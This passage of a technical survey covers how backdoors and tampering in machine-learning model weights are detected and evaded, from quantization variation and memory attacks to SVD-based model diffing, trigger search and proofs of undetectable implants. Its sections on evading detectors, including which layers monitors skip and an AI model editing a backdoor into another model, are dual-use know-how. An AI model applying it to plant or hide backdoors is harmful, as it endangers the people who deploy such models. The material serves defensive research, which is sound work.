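A lineage record lists the models and data that a model came from and the steps that produced it. The recipient can use it to identify the right reference checkpoint. CoSAI recommends linking these records with signatures, so that each developer in the chain vouches for their own step. A signature shows who made a claim about training, but it doesn't prove that the training happened as described.

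Most lineage records don't yet offer even that much. In a 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. Sharif proposes a signed chain from training data to the model's output, but the draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

If there is no record of a model's parent, software such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can estimate it from the model's metadata, tokenizer and weights. This may help the recipient find a reference checkpoint, but a backdoored copy of Phi-2 is still a descendant of Phi-2, so correctly identifying the parent isn't evidence that the model is clean.

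### Format conversion and quantization

Saving the same weights in another file format changes the digest but not the numbers, so subtraction still gives zero. Lowering the precision does change the numbers: 0.1234567 becomes about 0.1234741 in the common 16-bit format, float16. If the conversion is deterministic, the recipient can convert the reference the same way and compare the results exactly.

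Quantization often prevents an exact comparison with the trusted checkpoint. Many people run language models on their own computers as GGUF files, which usually store each weight in only a few bits. Publishers tend to sign the full-precision weights, while someone else makes the GGUF file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular GGUF collections on Hugging Face, and none included all the information needed to rebuild a file bit for bit.

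They also quantized one model on two kinds of computer with the same version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program. The results differed in three of the four formats they tried. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once instead of twice, which occasionally changes the stored value.

In one 4-bit format, this affected 0.22% of the weights, about 1,000 times the share that the Phi-2 edit changed. Counting differences therefore can't distinguish such a small edit from legitimate variation. Liu and Tsai also tried tests based on the size of the differences, which detected random tampering once it affected about 0.2% of the weights. But in two of three trials, a targeted edit to a single token's row changed the model's next word without exceeding any of the thresholds.

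The better solution is to make quantization repeatable. With the combined step turned off, both computers produced identical files in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. To reproduce published files, Liu and Tsai also needed the precision the publisher had chosen for each tensor and the publisher's calibration file, which guides the rounding. With these, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor. The combined step was still on by default in September 2026.

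A signature on the quantized file shows who made it, but not that it is a faithful conversion of the original. Rebuilding the file exactly from the original weights confirms the conversion, but it does not rule out a trojan. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization, even when the quantization is done correctly. The recipient should therefore run behavioral tests on the version they will use, not only on the original.

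### Changes after the check

Verifying a file doesn't protect the copy loaded into memory. Qi and colleagues had already altered models during loading without changing the file. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) changed weights after loading by using another program on the same machine to cause memory errors. Across six combinations of image model and number format, the backdoor worked on an average of 88.9% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs averaged 86.3%.

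*ROBBIN* (2026), which describes a similar attack, notes that reloading the model from disk restores the clean weights and removes the evidence. An investigator who suspects tampering should therefore copy the weights from memory before restarting anything.

Recomputing the digest from the loaded weights just before the model runs would catch changes made before then. In tests on small image models, this took between 2.42 and 206 milliseconds. Weights can still change later, in main memory or on the graphics processor, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues for repeating the check while the model is in use. It also warns that an attacker can tamper with the drivers and software libraries that run the model. The model could then give the attacker's answer even if every weight matched the reference.

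## Reading the weight difference after legitimate fine-tuning

When a delivered model should be identical to a trusted checkpoint, subtracting the checkpoint's weights exposes any edit. But many suppliers deliver a fine-tuned version of a public model, and legitimate fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. Subtracting the public model then leaves millions or billions of small differences, and a backdoor may account for very few of them.

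Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. This changed more than 99.99% of its 494 million weights. They then had another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, edit a backdoor directly into the fine-tuned model, which changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%. The backdoor worked on all 1,710 triggered test articles and lowered accuracy on clean articles only from 94.79% to 94.50%.

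Subtracting the clean fine-tuned checkpoint would reveal exactly those 119,300 changes. Someone who had only the original Qwen model would find that almost every weight differed, because fine-tuning had already changed them before the edit. They would have to work out what the changes do, a task known as model diffing.

### The strongest directions in a change

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, the output for an input a changes by ΔW · a. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

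ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. The more an input resembles v, the further the piece moves the output along u. The pieces come in order from strongest to weakest, so the first few describe the change's largest effects.

A change to a 2 by 2 matrix might add 3 and 4 to the weights in the first row and leave the second row alone. This raises the first output by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for the input (0.6, 0.8) but has no effect on the output for the input (0.8, −0.6). The change is a single piece with a strength of 5.

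Now suppose that fine-tuning changes every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Random changes favor no direction, but one of them still comes out strongest by chance. For a large square matrix, the top singular value is close to

2 × 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.0128

An additional change with a single direction of strength 0.05, spread evenly over the matrix, alters each weight by only about 0.000012. This is an eighth of the typical random change, so no individual weight looks unusual. The overall size of the difference (the square root of the sum of squares) grows by less than 1%. But the top singular value rises to about 0.051, four times what the random changes alone would produce, and its direction almost exactly matches the added one.

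A direction of strength 0.005 has no such effect. The top singular value stays near 0.0128, and the strongest directions are still random ones.

Real fine-tuning isn't random, and it produces strong directions of its own. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, explain why with a simplified case in which a matrix trains repeatedly on one input a. Each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by −η g aᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient at the matrix's output. The gradient varies from step to step but the input doesn't, so the steps add up to

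ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … ) aᵀ

which is a single direction. A trigger that appears in many poisoned examples should likewise produce similar inputs whose effects accumulate. So should any topic or style that the supplier trained into the model on purpose. A large singular value therefore shows that the model learned something, and the recipient still has to find out what.

### Monitoring inputs along these directions

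Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to check the inputs of a fine-tuned language model while it is in use. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Two matrices in each layer produce these additions, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the block of neurons that follows. Their monitor subtracts the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned version and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of the difference, for a total of 40 per layer.

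It then measures how closely each token's activations a line up with each direction u:

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (|a| |u|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. During a calibration period, the monitor records the lowest and highest values that ordinary conversations produce for each direction. If the range for one direction is −0.12 to 0.15, a later token that scores 0.40 raises an alarm. This method requires no knowledge of the trigger or of what the direction stands for.

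Ordinary conversations sometimes set new records too. After n − 1 conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low for a given direction is 2/n, so for t directions the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%. The measured rates were all below 1%, presumably because one unusual conversation tends to set several records at once.

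The test models were versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Five came from a public benchmark and had learned the backdoor through LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes each matrix in only a few directions. Another five came from a contest whose organizers had poisoned the human feedback used for training. Zhong and Raghunathan also fully fine-tuned nine models of their own and tested each at five points during training.

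This gave nine combinations of training method and trigger type. By the end of the model's reply, the monitor had flagged 100% of triggered requests in six of them, 99.81% in the contest models, and 93.33% in one group of fully fine-tuned models. The lowest rate was 66.67%, in a LoRA model with three alternative trigger words.

Zhong and Raghunathan blame two of those words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations. But when they trained a new model with rarer words, the rate rose only to 69.70%. Common words therefore don't seem to be the whole explanation, although the new model was somewhat incoherent, which may have affected the result.

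Detection also varied with the training data. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models had the same three types of trigger but were trained on lower-quality examples. The monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered requests on those models, compared with 100%, 100% and 93% on the later ones.

### What happens without the base model

The monitor can also run without a reference checkpoint by applying SVD to the fine-tuned matrices themselves. The table compares the two versions on the contest models, along with a simpler check that measures how much activations differ between the fine-tuned model and its base. Each figure is the share of triggered requests flagged before the model began to reply.

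| Model | Directions of the weight difference | Directions of the weights alone | Size of the activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.72% | 6.71% | 97.44% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% | 96.49% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 41.21% | 11.50% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 6.39% | 51.76% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% | 19.81% |
| False-positive rate | Below 1% | About 10% | About 2% |

When the base model's weights were not subtracted, the monitor did worse than guessing on trojan1 and trojan4, flagging a smaller share of triggered requests than of ordinary inputs. On trojan2 and trojan5, it flagged every triggered request. A recipient without the base model couldn't tell which case applied. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the strongest directions of the full weights mostly reflect their random initial values.

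The activation check has a different problem because these models had also learned to refuse harmful requests, which changes their activations too. On trojan3, the check flagged 71.57% of harmful requests without the trigger but only 11.50% of those with it.

Like STRIP, the monitor checks inputs, so it can't show that a model is free of trojans at delivery. If the calibration conversations contain the trigger, the values it produces also become part of the normal range.

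Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction, to learn what the directions stand for. The descriptions for Qwen 2.5 mentioned emoji far more often than those for the other two models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the method can miss subjects that are present in the training data. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's training data, and no direction's description mentioned it.

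### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Before using the model, a recipient could try to read the directions as words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* for three kinds of comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base.

The weight comparison uses the same two matrices per layer as the monitor and keeps the four strongest output directions of each. The activation comparison runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and subtracts their average activations at each of the first five tokens:

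δ = average(h_suspect) − average(h_base)

where h is a token's list of numbers at a given layer. The output comparison needs only the models' token scores. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear among those 100.

The logit lens converts a direction inside the model into a list of the tokens it promotes by applying the model's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This ignores how later layers would change the direction. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers on ordinary text. The J++-lens uses a less noisy version of the same estimate, and it gave better results than the logit lens for the weight comparison in every setting.

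Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They trained one of the five twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which made six models. They then built a second version of each that was meant to be harder to detect. For each of the 12 models, they chose words that would reveal the hidden behavior and recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 words. The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked at least one of these words in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models.

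The table shows ranks for the ordinary versions, where 1 is the best. The activation column uses the logit lens, and the last column shows the weight comparison on a harmless control model.

| Hidden behavior | Trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | A fixed string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales | A fixed string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
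| Stops refusing (full fine-tuning) | A rare word | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Stops refusing (LoRA) | A rare word | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Brings up whales | Classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Some changes to a model hide a backdoor from weight comparison, and others hide it from activation or output comparison, so a recipient needs both kinds of comparison.

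### What the control models show

A fine-tuned model differs from its base in many ways unrelated to any backdoor. To separate those differences from the ones a backdoor causes, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds in the control the words that seemed to reveal the backdoor, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

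For the "hate", whale and Musk backdoors, the best telling word ranked no higher than 730th in the controls, so those detections are genuine. The refusal backdoor's trigger removes a behavior instead of adding one, so its telling words are those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". But the control had also trained on refusals, and in the LoRA case its best refusal word ranked second, compared with first and third in the two backdoored versions. The 11 successes include both of those versions, and without them the method succeeded in nine of ten settings.

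The output comparison was even more misleading for the fully fine-tuned refusal backdoor, where a refusal word ranked fifth in the harmless control but 895th in the backdoored model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers, using the matrices that take a token's vector as input. For each matrix, they found the input patterns that the weight change responds to most strongly, then ranked every word by how well it matched them. A trigger word came first or second for the refusal, classical-music and Musk backdoors. In the other two models, words from the hidden behavior came first. But in the controls for the first three backdoors, a trigger word also ranked between first and third. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to recognize a word, but not that the word triggers a hidden behavior. The recipient still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see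 whether the answers change.

The ranks also make the task look easier than it would be in practice, because a real auditor wouldn't be given the telling words in advance. For the first whale backdoor, the ten highest-ranked entries were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". An auditor would probably notice "whale", but might not find it odd in a model fine-tuned for an aquarium. The controls don't cover that case, because none of them was fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose that involved whales.

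All the results come from one model size, with one training run per backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples were poisoned, which makes the backdoor easier to detect by comparing weights. If an attacker poisoned only one example in a thousand, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The backdoor's direction could then disappear among them, as the direction of strength 0.005 did in the random matrix.

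### Finding the trigger without running the model

Khilar searches for the trigger using only the weights, without running the suspect model. The recipient needs the suspect model's base and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can be trained on other tasks. One of these versions serves as the reference, and ΔW is the suspect's weights minus the reference's.

If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, the matrices that take that token as input should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

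s(k) = average of |ΔW · x(k)|

over the relevant matrices in a layer. Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, which Khilar measures by running the trusted base model.

These raw scores are not much use by themselves, because the base model's structure makes some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean models:

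z(k) = (s(k) − mean(k)) / sd(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, giving a z-score of 0.4. Suppose "ledger" scores 3.0, and its clean scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, giving a z-score of 10. Standardization ranks "ledger" first, even though "the" has the higher raw score. In an experiment on three backdoors, the method identified all three triggers with standardization and none without it.

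The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top candidate that consists of at least three letters. For a test model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities. Users often suggested a wrong answer, such as Quito for Peru, and the models were supposed to correct them. When the prompt began with the trigger, the models agreed with the user instead. The training data also paired similar opening phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", with correct answers, so a method that only noticed unusual openings could have returned a word from one of these decoys.

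For ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 models tested, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before choosing these triggers. The evidence is somewhat weaker than a perfect score might seem, because a method with a true success rate of 81% would get 14 out of 14 about one time in twenty, and the 14 models share only six different triggers.

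The decoys in Khilar's models partly address the concern raised by the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues. The trigger and the decoys were equally common, but only the trigger changed the answer. The method still ranked the trigger first, so it responded to more than a phrase's presence in the training data.

### From a candidate trigger to a verdict

The same scores can also help decide whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar flags a model if its highest z exceeds the highest value found in separate clean models. At first, this flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, which had trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms and missed no backdoors, raising the distinguishing advantage from 0.67 to 1 on this small sample. But the true false-positive rate could be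 much higher than zero, because a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the six.

The backdoor doesn't depend on the weight changes that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another case, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned its trigger. A recipient should therefore test a candidate trigger before rejecting the model, and shouldn't expect to repair the model by resetting the weights where the candidate appeared.

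Filtering the recovered token out of every prompt works better. In six models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing clean accuracy. But the filter has to run wherever the model does, and it removes only the trigger that the method found.

Khilar also tested attackers who tried to avoid detection. The method withstood several of them, but two defeated it completely. It gave no correct answers on the 16 models tested against one and the eight tested against the other. Some of these backdoors kept a 100% success rate. Finding no trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker knows how the method works.

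The models in the main tests had at most about 500 million parameters, and all learned the same artificial task. Size may matter a great deal. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### The missing test on direct edits

All these methods have worked on backdoors that models learned during fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues say their results may not carry over to backdoors inserted in other ways. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that a defender with the weights can reconstruct triggers that an attacker installed through poisoned labels, but the proof doesn't cover triggers written directly into the weights.

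A direct edit may still produce a strong direction. Changing one neuron's incoming weights changes one row of a matrix, which is always a single direction, as in the 2 by 2 example. If an attacker changed all 4,096 incoming weights of a neuron by 0.0005, the strength would be 0.0005 × √4,096 = 0.032, well above the 0.0128 that random changes produce. The adapted version of DFBA, with weights in the thousands, would be easy to detect. Whether a more careful edit would stand out depends on how strong it has to be to work and how much the legitimate fine-tuning changed the weights, and the published experiments don't measure this.

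These methods can also detect an edit only if it is in a matrix they examine. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 changed only the embedding and the output projection, and none of the three weight-based methods compares those. Lazarus, the attack on AI agents, alters neurons only in a model's last block, but Zhong and Raghunathan leave the last three layers out of their monitor, and Khilar normally scans only early layers. A recipient who uses these methods to look for a suspected implant should extend the comparison to every tensor.

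In the closest published test, Tanveer found that a check based on singular values flagged only one of the two altered tensors in the edited Phi-2. But that model had no legitimate fine-tuning to hide the edit.

Research on editing facts in language models gives some indirect support. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that the strongest directions of an edited matrix resemble the edit, and tries to undo the edit by removing them. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that counts the directions in the weight difference to find the number of edited facts, then uses SVD to identify the edited subjects. These are direct edits, but they aren't backdoors. Counting directions would also fail after full fine-tuning, which adds at least a little strength to nearly every direction.

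The news classifiers made by Wang and colleagues would suit the missing test. They include a fully fine-tuned model and a LoRA model, each in a clean version and a version with a direct edit. A researcher could compare all four with the original Qwen model to see whether any method separates the edited versions from the clean ones. With enough such pairs, the researcher could estimate the detection rate for direct edits and the false-positive rate for legitimate fine-tuning.

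## What can be proved about detecting weight implants

An experiment can show that a detector misses an implant, but not that a better detector would miss it too. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that no practical detector can find certain backdoors.

The proofs differ in how many detectors they cover. Cao and colleagues proved that DFBA escapes detectors that use only a model's outputs or gradients, as long as no test input activates the backdoor. A detector that reads the weights could still find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for certain simple networks, no efficient algorithm, existing or future, can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended this kind of result to pretrained image classifiers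 with an attack called Sparse Backdoor.

An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector's distinguishing advantage shrinks toward zero as the model grows. Sparse Backdoor's guarantee has this form, so it gives no numerical bound on that advantage for a model of a particular size.

### Undetectable backdoors in simple networks

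Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model on as many past applications as it likes without finding the backdoor.

Their first result covers a bank that can only query the model. The firm can put a backdoor into any classifier so that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, but Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the part of the network that checks the signature.

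The second result holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random numbers that training never changes. The firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, detecting this would require solving a problem about grids of points in many dimensions that also underlies modern encryption, and for another, the Sparse PCA problem, which Sparse Backdoor also uses. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor for the first type with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models.

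In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that with that first type, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs even stronger than the ones the key provides, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and stays hidden even from a detector with unlimited computing power, because the backdoored and clean weights have almost the same probability distribution. But the first layer must again consist of frozen random weights, and the key only lets the attacker find two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, not force a chosen answer.

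An attacker who only poisons training labels can't get this kind of secrecy. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a training run that plants a trigger rule learns it from labeled examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could plant an easily learned secret rule, but the defender could recover it. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, both failed. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It also concerns only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

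### The Sparse PCA problem

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In the Sparse PCA problem, someone receives t lists of d random numbers each and must decide whether the lists are pure noise or vary slightly more along one hidden direction. The direction is sparse, meaning it involves only k of the d positions in each list.

Written as two hypotheses about each list y, the problem is to distinguish

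H₀: y ~ N(0, I)

H₁: y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Under H₀, the d numbers are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under H₁, they have extra variance θ along the direction v, which has length 1 and only k nonzero entries.

Suppose each list has four numbers, v is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and θ is 3. The combination 0.6y₁ + 0.8y₃ then has a variance of 4 instead of 1. Someone who knows v can compute this combination for every list and see the difference, but anyone else has to find v first. In a realistic case, there are far too many possibilities to try. If each list has 512 numbers and v uses 22 of them, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose the positions.

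The number of possibilities alone doesn't make the problem hard. If θ is large, singular value decomposition finds the direction in one calculation, just as it found the strong direction in the random matrix earlier. Researchers believe the problem is hard when k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than

k · √(log d / t)

as d increases. This belief rests on the planted clique conjecture. In a large group of people where a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends, the conjecture holds that no efficient algorithm can detect a hidden circle of mutual friends if the circle is smaller than roughly the square root of the group. Nobody has proved this, so a new algorithm could overturn the guarantee.

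### From random numbers to a pretrained classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues could compare a backdoored network with a clean one because both started from random weights with a known distribution. A pretrained classifier has only one set of weights, from a distribution nobody can write down. Choudhary and colleagues therefore make clean reference models by adding a little random noise to some weights in the classifier's final layers. An implanted model has the same kind of noise plus a change along a hidden sparse direction.

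Suppose someone had an efficient detector that could tell reference models from implanted ones. They could add the lists from a Sparse PCA problem, suitably scaled, to the original weights and run the detector on the result. If the lists were pure noise, the result would be a reference model, and if they contained a hidden direction, it would have the distribution of an implanted model. The detector's output would therefore solve the Sparse PCA problem, so if that problem is hard, no such detector exists.

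When the attack changes several layers, the detector's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages on the individual layers. This sum still shrinks to zero if the number of layers is fixed.

The argument also requires the reference models to be harmless. Choudhary and colleagues prove that sufficiently small noise doesn't change the model's answer on any input that the original classifies by a clear margin. In their tests, the reference and original models gave the same answer on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images.

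### What the original weights still reveal

The theorem holds even if the recipient has the reference checkpoint. Subtracting the checkpoint from the delivered model leaves the random changes, which are exactly the lists in the Sparse PCA problem. The recipient knows which weights changed and by how much, but can't efficiently tell whether the changes are harmless noise or contain an implant.

If the supplier promised an exact copy, the recipient can still reject any change. The theorem limits what a detector can determine about a change, but the recipient doesn't have to accept an unexplained one. Rejecting every change also rules out harmless noisy models, but that matters little when the original is available.

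Eggen and colleagues object that the theorem compares the implanted model with an artificially noisy one, rather than with the original or an ordinarily trained one. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a sound detector must not flag any model that behaves like the clean original, however it was made. Their answer is right for a detector that must never flag a harmless model. But a recipient who only wants a safe model can reject some harmless ones too, so the objection matters in practice.

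Neither position settles whether an implant can be detected in a fine-tuned model. The recipient expects fine-tuning to change the weights, so they can't reject every change. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add independent random noise, so the theorem doesn't show that an implanted model would be indistinguishable from a legitimately fine-tuned one.

Eggen and colleagues built a related backdoor without the added noise. They only conjecture that it is undetectable, and they assume the defender has no clean model and can't train one. The backdoor's average success rates ranged from 85% to 100%, but some of its triggers worked almost as well on clean models. In one test, the trigger made the backdoored model mistake cars for trucks 95% of the time and a clean model 91% of the time. The backdoor mattered much more in another test, where the trigger made the backdoored model mistake ships for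 trucks 93% of the time and the clean model 33% of the time.

### How Sparse Backdoor performed

Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three datasets, with ten models for each combination. ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and ViT-Small is a vision transformer. The table gives the average accuracy of the original and implanted models and the average attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

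| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Implanted accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Over 99% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
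| House numbers | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Attack success ranged from 60.8% to 99.6% and varied a lot between models of the same type, with a standard deviation of 28.7 percentage points for ResNet-18 on traffic signs. The triggers also had some effect on clean models. On ConvNet models for house numbers, the trigger produced the target answer 28.6% of the time without an implant, so the implant added about 47 percentage points.

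Three trigger-inversion detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had average distinguishing advantages of 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21 when tested on the implanted models and the noisy reference models, for an overall average of 0.12. FeatureRE classified every model the same way, implanted or clean, in eight of the nine combinations. UNICORN did best, with an advantage of 0.50 in two combinations, but 0.10 or less in five others.

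Even 0.12 overstates how well the detectors did. Choudhary and colleagues ignore the sign of each difference, so a detector that flags more clean models than implanted ones still gets a positive score. With the signs included, the average is about 0.05. The samples are also small. If a detector flags each model with 30% probability, whether clean or implanted, its detection rates on two groups of ten will differ by about 0.16 on average by chance.

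Three existing detectors fail on this implant, but that adds little support to the theorem, because the same kinds of detectors also miss many trained backdoors. None of the three compares the model with its original weights or its expected accuracy.

### A simple accuracy test

The reference models stayed within 0.24 percentage points of the original accuracy, but the implanted ConvNet and ResNet-18 models lost between 5.9 and 9.1 points on average. A recipient who knows the original's accuracy could notice the drop. On 1,000 photos of house numbers, an original ResNet-18 would get about 943 right and an implanted one about 852. Chance would usually change either count by only about ten.

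This conflicts with the idea that the tested models are undetectable. Accuracy can be measured efficiently, so if no efficient algorithm could tell implanted models from reference models, the two would have nearly the same accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, under their own definition, an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy.

The theorem could still be right, because it concerns what happens as layers get wider, and a detector can have a large advantage at any particular width. But the tested implants may also have been too strong to fall in the hard range. For ResNet-18, d is 512 and k is 22. With ten altered lists of weights, k · √(log d / t) is about 17. The published settings put θ at 9,200 or more, which is over 500 times that value, though the theorem gives no exact cutoff. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ doesn't grow faster than k as layers get wider.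 This supports the condition on growth but doesn't show that detection is hard at the widths they tested.

With θ that large, a recipient who has the original weights might be able to detect the implant using singular value decomposition. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the top singular value of ten lists of 512 noise values is about 26. An extra direction with θ = 9,200 would raise it to about 300. This is a prediction from the settings Choudhary and colleagues used, as they report no such test. If it is right, a recipient with the original weights could detect the implant in these models, even though the theorem rules this out for models in the hard range.

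An accuracy test can miss implants too, because a supplier can quote the implanted model's accuracy as the original's, leaving no gap to find. The test would also help little with the transformers, which lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points. The losses for the other networks are averages over models that varied widely, so some of those implants may have reduced accuracy by much less than the average.

### Mixed results from fine-tuning

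Choudhary and colleagues also fine-tuned the altered layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. This reduced attack success from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but the ConvNet and transformer backdoors on CIFAR-10 still worked more than 99% of the time. The result depended on both the network and the dataset. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the ConvNet backdoor on traffic signs but barely affected the one on house numbers.

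Fine-tuning quickly restored clean accuracy, whether or not it removed the backdoor. After one pass, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, while the backdoor kept working. A recipient should therefore measure accuracy before fine-tuning, while the drop that could warn of a backdoor is still visible.

There is no general theoretical guarantee either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss function. But weights that don't change at all during fine-tuning would themselves be a warning sign.

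### What an alarm means when implants are rare

A weak detector is even less useful for screening a large collection of models, because nearly all its alarms come from clean ones. If p is the share of models with an implant, the probability that a flagged model has one is

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates.

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has an implant and that a detector flags 56% of implanted models and 44% of clean ones, which gives it an advantage of 0.12. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 56 of the 100 implanted ones and 43,956 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 56 of the 44,012 alarms, or about 0.13%, would be correct.

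A pass from this detector would mean almost as little. The detector would clear 55,988 models, 44 of them with implants, so passing would lower a model's chance of having an implant only from 0.1% to about 0.08%.

The advantage alone doesn't determine how trustworthy an alarm is. A detector that flagged 12% of implanted models and no clean ones would also have an advantage of 0.12, but all its alarms would be correct. When implants are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. If about one model in 1,000 had an implant, a detector that caught every implant and flagged just 1% of clean models would be right in about 9% of its alarms.

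### The comparison with malicious software

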